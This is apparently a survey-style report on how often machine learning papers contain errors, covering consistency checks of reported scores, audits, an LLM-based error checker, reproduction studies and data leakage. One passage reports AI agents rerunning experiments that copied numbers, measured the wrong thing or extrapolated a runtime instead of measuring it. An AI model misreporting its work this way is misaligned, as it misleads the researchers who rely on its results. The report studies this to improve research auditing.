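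Some venues have adopted narrower measures. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* created a track for papers that publicly reimplement and validate work the journal has already published. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Conference publishes peer-reviewed critiques but is much less prominent than the main conferences. In 2026 CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, began letting researchers upload experiment logs, mainly to record how much computation they used.

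### From a bug to a retraction

For a bug to appear in the retraction statistics as a bug, several things have to happen:

1. Someone has to find it. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that only 40% to 50% of papers at the leading conferences have public code, so outsiders can't inspect the rest.
2. The finder has to show that it changes the conclusion. An influential OpenAI paper on training models from human feedback used an equation that later turned out to give only an upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has recalculated the results that relied on it.
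3. The finder has to tell someone who can act. A post on social media may warn other researchers without ever reaching a publisher.
4. The authors or the publisher have to accept that the paper needs correcting. If the authors of a conference paper refuse, there may be nobody with the power to overrule them.
5. The publisher has to choose retraction over a milder remedy. Li's revised preprint on model sizes and the warnings on the HAL leaderboard both corrected serious errors, and neither was a retraction.
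6. The notice has to state the real cause. Spectrum reported that Hindawi retracted a machine learning study on predicting autism for manipulated peer review, although critics had complained about its unclear methods. If the study also had a bug, the record wouldn't show it.

The losses at the six steps multiply, so if half of the remaining cases got through each step, only 1 in 64 bugs that change a paper's conclusion would appear in the records under the right reason. The true proportions are unknown, and some are probably much lower than half.

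The 0.08% retraction rate for computer science can understate or overstate how often bugs invalidate results, because it omits most errors but includes thousands of papers that publishers retracted for other reasons. Only the retractions that involve errors can serve as a minimum. Problems with analysis account for 1.0% of retractions, or about 1 in 120,000 published papers, and not all of those problems were bugs. Even if every computer science retraction involved a bug, the rate would be only about 1 in 1,200, and it would leave out every error that never led to a retraction.

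## Checking published papers for wrong numbers and formulas

Audits don't depend on someone complaining, as retractions do, because researchers choose a set of papers in advance and apply the same checks to each one. The easiest audits need only the papers themselves, since some mistakes produce false formulas or numbers that contradict each other.

### Scores that cannot all be true

Many machine learning programs sort cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how the program's answers turned out. The earlier table of a checker's results was a confusion matrix, with faulty papers in place of diseased patients. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give this example:

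| | Program flags it | Program passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Negative cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is 80/100, or 0.800. Precision is 80/170, or 0.471. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the program gets right, is (80 + 810)/1,000, or 0.890.

Papers often print only the scores, but a reader can usually work back to the four counts. Suppose a paper describes this test set and reports a recall of 0.800, a precision of 0.471 and an accuracy of 0.940. The recall means the program found 80 positive cases and missed 20. The precision means it flagged 170 cases, 90 of them wrongly. That makes 110 errors, so the accuracy must be 0.890. An accuracy of 0.940 would mean only 60 errors. Either at least one of the scores or the description of the test set is wrong.

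The check also works in reverse if the paper doesn't give the number of positive cases. If π is the share of positive cases, r is recall and p is precision, then

1 − accuracy = π(1 − r) + πr(1 − p)/p

where π(1 − r) is the share of cases that the program misses and πr(1 − p)/p is the share that it flags wrongly. The three scores in the invented paper give π = 0.055. They would fit a test set with 5.5% positive cases, so they contradict any statement elsewhere in the paper that the share was 10%.

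*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents software that automates such checks. The software searches for any combination of correct answers that would produce all the reported scores after rounding. In the paper's example, a program classifies 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases correctly, for an accuracy of 0.8464. Changing that figure to 0.8474, a difference of about one more correct answer, makes the set of scores impossible. The check is deterministic and runs in ordinary code, without relying on a model's judgement.

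The check still depends on knowing how the researchers calculated their scores. They often divide the data into five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, repeat this until every part has been tested, and average the five scores. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, give an example in which averaging the precision scores gives 0.761, while calculating precision from the pooled predictions gives 0.747. Software that wrongly assumed pooling could report a contradiction where there was none. For this reason, Baygin and colleagues caution that inconsistent scores do not prove an error in the experiment itself.

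### Audits of software defect prediction

Shepperd and colleagues audited 49 papers that tested programs for predicting which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. The papers reported 2,456 results, of which 262 (10.7%) were inconsistent and 715 (29.1%) came with too little information to check. Of the results that the team could check, 15% were inconsistent.

Sixteen of the 22 papers with errors had impossible confusion matrices. The other six had only a statistical mistake, running many significance tests without making the threshold stricter. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests would produce about five false positives if every method were equally good. Uncorrected testing is a methodology error, so 16 of 49 (33%) is the better figure for wrong numbers. Fourteen papers gave too little information for the team to check their matrices, and excluding them raises the share to 16 of 35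 (46%).

These shares partly depend on how many results a paper contains. The papers reported between 1 and 751 results each, with a median of 12. If 1% of results contained a random typing mistake, a paper with 12 results would have an 11% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a paper with 751 would be almost certain to contain one.

Some of the 262 inconsistencies may also be false alarms. Kovács and Fazekas point out that DConfusion, the older tool the team used, doesn't account for averaging over several test sets. The team allowed a recalculated score to differ from the published one by up to 0.05, which would cover a gap as small as the one between 0.761 and 0.747 but might not cover larger gaps.

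Shepperd's team could not tell what had caused the inconsistencies. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that offers a little evidence. DConfusion's developers had found contradictions in several papers, and the papers' authors confirmed that a typing mistake had caused them. Such a mistake makes the table wrong, but the conclusion may still hold if the researchers drew it from the correct figures.

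The 2019 audit contains a similar slip. Its text reports errors in 22 of the 35 papers with checkable matrices, but its table shows 19 in that group and 3 among the other 14 papers. The total of 22 in 49 is correct, and the slip does not affect the audit's conclusions.

Destefanis and colleagues, who include most of the 2019 team, audited a random sample of 101 papers from the same field, published between 2019 and 2023. They looked for nine kinds of issue and found 427 issues, with at least one in 100 of the 101 papers.

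| Issue | Papers with it, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
| Scores that can mislead when one class is rare | 68 |
| No indication of how much results vary | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Too little detail to reproduce the experiment | 42 |
| No link to the data | 34 |
| No clear test on separate data | 31 |
| Many significance tests without a correction | 18 |

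The change from 22 in 49 papers to 100 in 101 does not show a rise in the error rate, because the new audit did not check confusion matrices, and a paywall or a missing link does not make a result false. The row on separate data is the most worrying for the accuracy of results. In 24 papers the researchers apparently did not test on data kept out of training, so a model could have scored well by memorising its examples. In another seven, the auditors could not tell. These would be methodology errors, or in the unclear cases perhaps only poor descriptions.

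The number of issues per paper did not fall over the five years. Frequently cited papers were not clearly better than the rest, so a reader can't use citations to pick out the reliable ones.

### Audits of medical imaging

Accuracy scores for programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina aren't always comparable, even though most researchers test on the same 20 images. Each image shows the retina as a disc inside a rectangle, and the area outside the disc makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers score only the disc. Others score the whole rectangle, which raises accuracy because the outer area contains no vessels and is easy to classify. A program that correctly classifies 94% of the pixels in the disc and all of those outside it would score 95.8% on the full image.

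In *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores from 100 papers against both ways of counting. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the others fitted exactly one, which showed how the researchers had counted even if they hadn't reported it. Most of the papers ranked methods by scores that were not comparable. Destefanis and colleagues mistakenly cite the 30% as the share of papers with inconsistencies, which could be quite different from the share of scores.

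None of this requires faulty code. Even if each team's program counted exactly the pixels the team wanted, a claim to have beaten an earlier method could be false, because part of the improvement came from counting easier pixels.

Arithmetic can sometimes reveal a mistake in how researchers handled their data. One widely used dataset for predicting premature birth has 300 recordings, only 38 of them positive. Researchers often add artificial positive cases that closely resemble the real ones, to give the model more to learn from. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, near-copies of test cases end up in the training set, a form of data leakage.

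One paper on this dataset reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity (the share of negative cases correctly identified) of 0.9733, averaged over five parts of the data. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways to distribute the real recordings over five parts and found that none could produce those scores. They then assumed 244 positive cases, the paper's count after adding artificial ones, and soon found a distribution that could, so the test set probably contained artificial cases. Another team had already reached the same conclusion by reimplementing the methods from 11 papers, which took far more work.

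Fazekas and Kovács also tested seven highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that could have been typing mistakes. In the other two, the scores did not fit the experiments the papers described. One of these reported accuracies higher than both recall and specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The other used an unusual weighting that made recall the same as accuracy, and the contradictions disappeared once they took this into account.

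### A language model reads 2,500 papers

Consistency software works only on certain scores reported in a certain form, and it can't check a proof or detect that a paragraph contradicts a table. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to look for a much wider range of mistakes. GPT-5 first reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in a proof and contradictory statements. A second GPT-5 reviewer then removes the items it classifies as false alarms and marks the rest as minor or potentially substantive. The instructions exclude matters of judgement, including the choice of experimental design, so many methodology errors are outside the checker's scope. The checker also reads only the paper, not the code.

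Bianchi and colleagues ran it on a random sample of papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), at a cost of less than $0.50 per paper.

| Venue and years | Papers | Flags per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% |
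| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% |

The 2,500 papers averaged 4.66 flags each, and only 19 had none. About 27% of papers across the three venues had at least one potentially substantive flag. The ICLR sample includes older papers, in which the checker flagged fewer mistakes, so the table does not show that ICLR papers are written more carefully.

Formulas and other mathematics accounted for 54.0% of the flags, and explanations or definitions in the text for 31.4%. Tables and figures, where most experimental results appear, accounted for 9.3%, or fewer than one such flag for every two papers. The remaining 5.3% were wrong cross-references, such as a mention of Figure 7 instead of Figure 2.

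The label "potentially substantive" covers mistakes that could change a result or its interpretation, as well as mistakes that could confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One paper received the label for overstating the size of a public dataset by a factor of 100. At the other extreme, a faulty step in a paper on control theory invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. A human reviewer also built a counterexample showing that a theorem in a paper on neural networks for graphs was false.

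The last two cases are invalidated results, though neither involved a program. Bianchi and colleagues judge that most of the mistakes were minor and did not affect the main conclusions. They do not report how many papers had a conclusion that failed.

### How far to trust the flags

To measure precision, the team randomly drew 60 papers from those with a potentially substantive flag and judged all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. This selection left out about 73% of the full sample. Precision in those other papers could be lower, or higher if their flags were mostly simple slips that are easy to verify.

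The study's authors judged the checker's flags, and they had an interest in the checker doing well. They report disagreeing about which mistakes were substantive, but don't report how often they agreed on which flags were real. Readers can easily verify many of the printed examples, but judgements from outside the team would be stronger evidence.

The precision of the substantive flags matters more here, but the study reports neither that nor the number of substantive flags among the 53 false alarms. The checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the judges agreed with that label for 62 of them. If none of the false alarms were marked substantive, 62 of 76 substantive flags were right (82%). If all 53 were, 62 of 129 were right (48%). Applying those limits to the 27% of papers with a substantive flag suggests that roughly 13% to 22% of papers have a substantive mistake,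 but this estimate is crude because some papers have several such flags.

The true share could still be higher than 22%, because the checker also underrates some mistakes. Of the confirmed mistakes that the checker had marked as minor, the judges considered 24 substantive. Nobody reviewed the papers with only minor flags, and they may contain more such mistakes.

To measure recall, the team took five of their own papers, made three copies of each, and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in all. Over three runs, the checker found 60.0% of the planted errors on average. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), but each category contained too few errors for the difference to mean much. Even if the 90 errors counted as independent tests, the margin of error on the overall figure would be about 10 percentage points either way.

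If both measurements applied to the whole sample, they would give an estimate of the true number of mistakes:

mistakes per paper = flags per paper × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This is only a rough guide, because planted errors may differ from natural ones. Authors and reviewers have already missed any mistake that remains in a published paper, so it may be harder to spot than a planted one. In that case, the checker's recall on real mistakes would be below 60% and the number of mistakes would be above 6.5.

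Bianchi and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate per paper, but it could be high, judging by their figures. If 16.8% of flags are wrong, a paper gets an average of 0.78 false flags. If those fall at random, a paper with no mistakes has about a 54% chance of receiving at least one. The finding that 99.2% of papers had a flag is therefore weaker evidence of widespread errors than it looks, although it's quite plausible that nearly every long technical paper has a slip somewhere. Measuring the rate directly requires papers without known errors, and a later benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), includes such clean copies.

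Many of the false alarms came from converting the papers into text for the model. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. In another, the checker misread the indentation of a printed algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. It also flagged a paper's use of Z for a probability vector because researchers normally use Z for something else, even though the paper defined it clearly.

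### Whether mistakes are becoming more common

The average number of flags per paper rose at all three venues. At NeurIPS it rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%. At ICLR it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025.

Longer documents could explain some of the increase, since each extra page gives the checker more to flag. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file in 2024, so the later files contain material that many earlier ones left out. To allow for this, Bianchi and colleagues reran the checker on the first 10 pages of each NeurIPS paper. The number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag still increased, so longer files can't explain all of it.

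This comparison covers only NeurIPS. The rise at ICLR was smaller and happened over a longer period, and growing appendices might account for more of it. The 10-page limit also doesn't control for content. If recent papers pack more equations into the same space, they will contain more mistakes even if researchers are just as careful with each equation. The study doesn't break precision down by year either, so the number of false alarms might also have changed.

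Bianchi and colleagues suggest that deadlines, rapid growth and overworked reviewers make mistakes harder to avoid. Their guess is reasonable, given that ICLR submissions grew from 1,013 for 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, but they did not test it. The same pressures could lead to more bugs in code, which the checker could not count.

### Wrong formulas and wrong code

Researchers write the program and the paper separately, so a mistake in one need not appear in the other. A 2021 ICLR paper on federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many different places, shows how. It used a standard formula for the loss, the quantity that a program tries to reduce during training:

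ℓ = log(1 + e^(−μ))

The paper gave the derivative of the loss with respect to μ as −μ/(1 + e^μ), but the correct derivative is −1/(1 + e^μ). The checker and the human reviewer both marked this mistake as substantive.

The error may well have had no effect on the experiments. Machine learning libraries normally calculate derivatives automatically from the loss, so the researchers had no need to type this one into their code. If they had, they would probably have noticed, because the program would have moved μ in the wrong direction and increased the loss, at least whenever μ was negative. At μ = −1, for example, the correct derivative is −0.73 and the printed one is +0.73.

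Contradictions between a paper's text and its tables are similarly ambiguous. In a paper on robot simulation, the text gave 500 optimisation steps and a table gave 1,000. One of those numbers must be wrong, but the published results may still match what the program produced with the number of steps it actually ran. The mistake would still cause trouble for anyone reimplementing the experiment from the paper.

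Most bugs make a paper's results wrong but leave its text reading correctly. For example, the written description of the robot benchmark that loaded an outdated instruction could have been accurate. Consistency checks don't find these bugs either, because a fault that changes the program's answers also changes the confusion matrix, and the scores calculated from that matrix will still agree with each other. Gzip's inflated score on the Kirundi news articles would pass because it corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

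A few bugs produce visible signs in the published paper. A bug in *Sample More, Reflect Less* gave two different methods identical scores, and an attentive reader of the table could have wondered why. But nothing in the text of Li's paper on model sizes revealed the floor in its scoring code. Benjamin and Lawrence found it by running the program.

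## Rerunning and reimplementing published experiments

Repeating an experiment can expose errors that cannot be found by reading the paper. Several teams have tried to repeat the experiments in sets of papers, either by rerunning the original code or by writing new code from the papers' descriptions. Their success rates range from 25% to 86%, but the teams used different criteria for choosing papers and defining success, and they rarely recorded why an attempt failed.

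### Which bugs each method can expose

| Fault in the original experiment | Rerunning the authors' code | Writing new code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the released training code | Repeats it | Can expose it |
| Bug in the released scoring code | Repeats it | Can expose it, unless the new program borrows the scoring code |
| Fault in the data files | Repeats it | Repeats it if the files are the same |
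| Bug in a shared software library | Repeats it if the version is the same | Repeats it if the new program uses the same library |
| Copying mistake, or a bug that the authors fixed before releasing the code | Can expose it | Can expose it |
| Methodology error described in the paper | Repeats it | Repeats it |

In the gzip case, rerunning the code would have reproduced the published scores, because the code contained the generous tie-breaking rule. A programmer who built a classifier from the 14-line program printed in the paper would have got lower scores and might have asked why.

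Even reimplementing an experiment can fail to reveal a bug if the definition of success is loose. If an attempt succeeds whenever its score is within 10% of the published one, a bug that raised the published score from 78 to 80 will go unnoticed.

### One person's attempt at 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes the largest set of reimplementations. Raff alone tried to implement the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. An attempt succeeded if the new program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Where a paper ranked methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. By these standards, Raff reproduced 162 papers (63.5%) and failed with 93.

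The selection probably raised the success rate. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explained. Raff also excluded any paper whose code Raff had read before succeeding, and a programmer is most likely to look at the original code when stuck. But a specialist in each topic might have succeeded more often. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, and one eventual success took four and a half years of intermittent work.

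Raff did not record the causes of failure at the time, but later recalled unclear notation, missing steps, derivatives left for the reader to work out, and missing hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). Raff rarely suspected that a result was false or came from a seriously flawed program. This is only weak evidence that serious bugs were rare, because Raff had not inspected the authors' programs.

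Raff's correspondence with authors also suggests that missing information was a common problem. Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The replies could explain that gap by supplying missing details, but it could also be that authors tended to ignore questions about methods that never worked well.

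### Weak baselines in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show a user. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, searched six conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed neural networks for ranking recommendations. They found 26 and could obtain working code and suitable data for 12 of these (46%). That percentage measures whether outsiders could run an experiment, not whether its results were right. For three of the 12 papers, the team could not reproduce the published numbers exactly.

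The team tested each method on its original data with its original metrics, alongside simpler methods that they had carefully tuned. Simpler methods beat 11 of the 12 neural networks, and the remaining one was clearly better on only one dataset. The team attributes this mainly to a methodology error by researchers, who had put great effort into tuning their own methods and much less into the baselines.

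They also read the code, which a rerun would not require, and found that many of the programs misused the test data. A neural network usually trains in epochs, or passes through the training data, and its accuracy varies from epoch to epoch. Researchers should decide when to stop by checking the model on a separate validation set. In seven of the 12 papers, the code instead used the test data to pick the epoch, or simply reported the best test score.

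Choosing the epoch with the best test score is a form of data leakage that inflates the reported result by chance. Suppose a model's test score varies randomly between epochs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the scores are independent, the best of 20 will be about 1.9 points above the average, which is enough to create an apparent improvement. Whether this is a bug depends on what the researchers meant the code to do. One of the seven papers, *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, became a standard baseline for later work.

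Rerunning the original code for a method called SpectralCF on the original data files would not have revealed the problem, which was in the files themselves. The SpectralCF paper supplied training and test sets for one dataset, the only one on which the method could compete with simpler ones. Items that were popular in the training set had quite different popularity in the test set, which a random split would be unlikely to produce. When the team made a new random split, SpectralCF did worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

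Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues corrected the stopping rule and tuned the baselines in the same experiments, so their audit can't show how many of the 11 reversals came from faults in code or data.

### Results with and without the authors' code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues compared papers that shared code with papers that didn't. They took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They could not get the data or hardware needed for eight of the 30, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. They called a paper reproduced if every experiment they completed led to the original conclusion, and partly reproduced if only some did.

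| Available material | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data alone. They conclude that sharing code makes research much more reproducible. That is likely, but the sample is small enough that a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time even if sharing code made no difference.

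The comparison also mixes two kinds of test, because the team mostly reran the authors' code when they had it and wrote their own otherwise. Some of the gap could therefore come from bugs that the reruns repeated and the new programs did not. Gundersen and colleagues warn that a successful rerun may not reflect a true finding unless someone has checked and understood the code.

Public code doesn't always lead to a successful rerun. In *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics* (2022), Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with public code and data. Gundersen and colleagues cite their success rate as 25%, or two papers, with a margin of error from about 3% to 65% because the sample is so small. Arvan and colleagues recommend that conferences require self-contained packages of code and data and evaluate them at publication.

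### Five reruns of each result

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a much larger and more controlled set of reruns in *ReproBridge*. They started with 742 "Spotlight" papers from the 2026 ICML conference, of which 241 had public code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of these at random, then dropped 14 that lacked essential files, needed too much computing power or depended on closed commercial models.

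Five people independently tried to reproduce the same 1,463 results from the remaining 36 papers, using separate servers. They could use AI coding assistants but had to inspect the code that ran. When a paper and its code conflicted, they followed the paper. This makes the test stricter than an ordinary rerun, because correcting a mismatch could change the score.

The team then checked whether the published score was close enough to the five new ones. If m is the mean of the new scores and s is their standard deviation, the acceptable range is

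m ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), or about m ± 3.04s

with a minimum margin of 1% of m. The multiplier 2.78 gives a 95% range when there are only five scores, and the 1/5 allows for uncertainty in their mean.

| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published score inside the range | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Published score outside the range | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, software conflicts or code defects prevented a result | 186 | 12.7% |
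| Computing limits or restricted access prevented a result | 65 | 4.4% |

A score inside the range could still be wrong. If the five new scores were 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, the mean would be 84 and the standard deviation 3.2, so any published score from 74.4 to 93.6 would pass. A bug that added four points to the original score could easily go undetected. The team also reran only each paper's own method, so the audit would miss a bug that made a baseline look worse.

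These figures are shares of results, not papers, and Wang and colleagues caution that the figures are not a reproduction rate for the whole conference. Spotlight papers with usable code may well be more reliable than average.

### Paper-code contradictions and released bugs

Wang and colleagues also had AI agents compare the 36 papers with their code without running it. The agents recorded 238 contradictions. They found at least one conflicting hyperparameter in 26 papers, a conflicting training objective (the quantity that training optimizes) in 22, and a conflicting metric in 13. The learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, was 0.0001 in one paper but 0.001 in its code.

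No human validated the full list, and the team did not measure how the contradictions affected the scores. The reruns suggest that many had little effect. At least 26 of the 36 papers had a contradiction, but only 183 of the 1,212 results that the reproducers could compute (15%) fell outside the acceptable range. Harmful contradictions could still have affected some of the other 85% undetected, either because the range was wide or because the reproducers overlooked the conflict and ran the code as it was.

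Even a serious bug in released code may not have affected the published result. In the code for one of the papers, *Effective Model Pruning*, the data loader took each image's label from the name of its folder. All 10,000 validation images were in a single folder, so they all got the same label. An AI agent that ran this code got a loss of 8.898. With the images sorted into the right folders, the loss was 2.288, close to the paper's 2.303. The authors had presumably sorted the images on their own computers.

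The code for another paper skipped any data file it could not read. The saved files referred to the software package by an old name, so the program loaded none of them, finished without an error message and wrote a plausible table of results. Someone who ran it could blame the paper for a wrong number that the original program never produced.

### Matching numbers that nobody measured

People and AI agents can also make mistakes when they rerun experiments. Wang and colleagues gave agents the 1,029 results that humans had reproduced, then checked the agents' numbers and how the agents had obtained them. They counted an outcome as invalid if, for example, the agent had copied a number or measured something else.

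Two people reviewed 818 outcomes from eight papers and judged 39 of them (4.8%) invalid. Of these, 33 came from the 409 attempts in which agents had only the original code, a rate of 8%. The other six came from attempts with a repaired and better documented version. In one case, the agent extrapolated from part of a run and reported that an epoch took 206 seconds, when it actually took 32.5.

The team also tested two AI auditors on the same outcomes. The one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 31 of the 39 invalid outcomes, and the one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 24. Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes. Without such an audit, a count of matching numbers would include some experiments that the agents had not run as specified.

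### How many papers release code

All these reruns depend on public code. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched the papers accepted at five leading conferences for links to code, tried to download it, and used a language model to check what it contained. Their counts give these shares of accepted papers with code for training or testing:

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
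| CVPR | 39% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV (every two years) | 42% | – | 48% | – | 41% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 51% |
| ICML | 31% | 40% | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| All five combined | 39% | 43% | 47% | 48% | 47% |

Code sharing mostly levelled off in 2025 at the five conferences, according to counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues. It rose slightly at ICML, from 43.7% to 44.5%, and fell sharply only at ICCV, although they describe a marked decline at all five.

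Many repositories are also incomplete. In 2025 only 39% of the accepted papers had public training code. An outsider who has only the testing code and a finished model can recalculate the scores but can't repeat the training or look for bugs in it. An audit limited to papers with code therefore provides little evidence about more than half of the literature. Authors who expect others to read their code may also check it more carefully.

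### Coding errors in economics and political science

The Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of social science research, had teams rerun published code and also look for coding errors, a step that the machine learning audits mostly omit. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024, with more than 350 co-authors) reports the results for 110 recent papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 journals that require authors to share data and code.

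The teams fully reproduced the results of more than 85% of the papers from the original materials. They also found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages or broken file paths. Since fewer than 15% of the papers were not fully reproducible, at least about 10% must have contained a coding error and still been fully reproducible.

This is direct evidence that a successful rerun can leave a bug undetected, but it doesn't show how often the errors mattered. The version published in *Nature* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of statistically significant estimates remained significant and kept the same direction in robustness checks. In these checks, researchers change reasonable choices in the analysis, such as which variables to include, so the other 28% is not the share of conclusions that coding errors overturned.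 The median re-estimated effect was 99% of the published one, although a median can hide large changes in a minority of papers.

The 25% figure may not apply to machine learning. Economists often analyse a fixed dataset with relatively short scripts, while a machine learning experiment may depend on a large body of code, random numbers and specialised hardware. This added complexity creates more opportunities for bugs. It could also make bugs harder for an outside team to detect, so a similar project in machine learning might find a lower rate even if the true rate was higher.

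### How much failure could be due to bugs

Apart from bugs, an attempt to reproduce a result can fail because the paper omits a detail, the dataset has changed, the method depends on random numbers or the computer is different. Some results in *ReproBridge* are speed measurements, which depend on how busy the machine is. Researchers may also have reported the best of several training runs, in which case a single rerun will usually score lower.

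Gundersen and colleagues made the most detailed list of obstacles, recording 69 problems in their 22 attempts. Of these, 24 were ambiguous descriptions of the method, the experiment or the implementation. In five papers, the dataset available online did not match the one described, and the team reproduced none of those. Four papers did not specify their random seeds, the starting values for random number generators, but the team at least partly reproduced all four. The list includes one error in an article's text but has no category for bugs that make code give wrong results, so it can't show how many failures such bugs caused.

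Wang and colleagues looked at 813 cases in which an AI agent failed with the original code but succeeded with the improved version. Their AI-assisted review attributed about 12% of these recoveries to repairing code or adding missing code, and 26% to clearer instructions about the experiment. But the agent reproduced the published score with the improved version in all these cases, so the code faults are evidence of careless releases more than of wrong findings. Where agents failed with both versions, the main causes were mismatches between paper and code, typos in the paper and random variation.

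The 183 scores outside the acceptable range are a better guide to wrong results. They make up 15% of the results that humans could compute, and some have harmless causes, so the bugs these reruns exposed probably affected fewer than one in seven published scores. The share of overturned conclusions should be even lower, since many score changes don't affect how methods rank. These estimates apply to highly rated papers with usable code.

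It also leaves out every bug that the reruns repeated. The economics and political science results suggest that such bugs could be common, since at least one paper in ten contained a coding error that did not prevent full reproduction. The machine learning audits provide no comparable figure because they generally recorded whether the numbers matched and did not search systematically for bugs when they did.

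## Surveys of data leakage in fields that use machine learning

Rerunning a program repeats any data leakage in it, so people usually find leakage by checking how an experiment used its data. Reviewers in medicine, law, biology and other fields have checked more than a thousand papers that use machine learning as a tool. In many of their reviews, more than half of the papers had leakage. Much of it comes from mistakes in experimental design rather than bugs, and its effect on the results varies greatly.

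### How random data can seem predictable

Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, half of them ill, and records whether each of 10,000 genes is active in each patient. Each gene has a 50% chance of being active in any patient, ill or healthy, so no gene can predict the illness. A gene matches the diagnosis when it is active in an ill patient or inactive in a healthy one. Each gene has about a 0.6% chance of matching in at least 16 of the 20 patients, so about 59 of the 10,000 genes will do so by luck.

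The researcher keeps those 59 genes and only then splits the patients into ten for training and ten for testing. The chosen genes match the diagnosis in about 81% of all the patients, so they also match it in about 81% of the test patients. A program that takes a majority vote among the 59 genes will get nearly every test patient right, but it would be right only half the time on new patients.

The test was unfair because the researcher had used the test patients' diagnoses to choose the genes. The remedy is to split the patients first and choose the genes using only the ten training patients. Some genes would match those ten patients' diagnoses by luck, but they would match the test patients' diagnoses only half the time, so the score would correctly show that the program had learned nothing.

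### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into eight types. It doesn't separate coding mistakes from design choices, but some types are more likely to result from one than the other.

| Type | Example | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a model on its own training data | Design choice |
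| Preprocessing all the data together | Filling in missing values before the split | Either |
| Selecting features on all the data | The gene example | Either |
| Duplicates | The same record in both the training and test data | Slip |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it | Design choice |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later events than those in the test | Design choice |
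| Non-independence | Images of the same patient in both sets | Either |
| Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test | Design choice |

Preprocessing errors are hard to classify as bugs or methodology errors because the whole error can be the order of two lines of code. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* gives an example in which one line adds artificial cases to a dataset and a later line splits it. The published program would look the same whether the programmer knew the right order but misplaced a line, which is a bug, or thought the order didn't matter, which is a methodology error.

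The taxonomy is also broader than earlier ones. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that previous work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but include it because it inflates scores in the same way. A narrower definition would give lower counts.

### From 329 papers to 648

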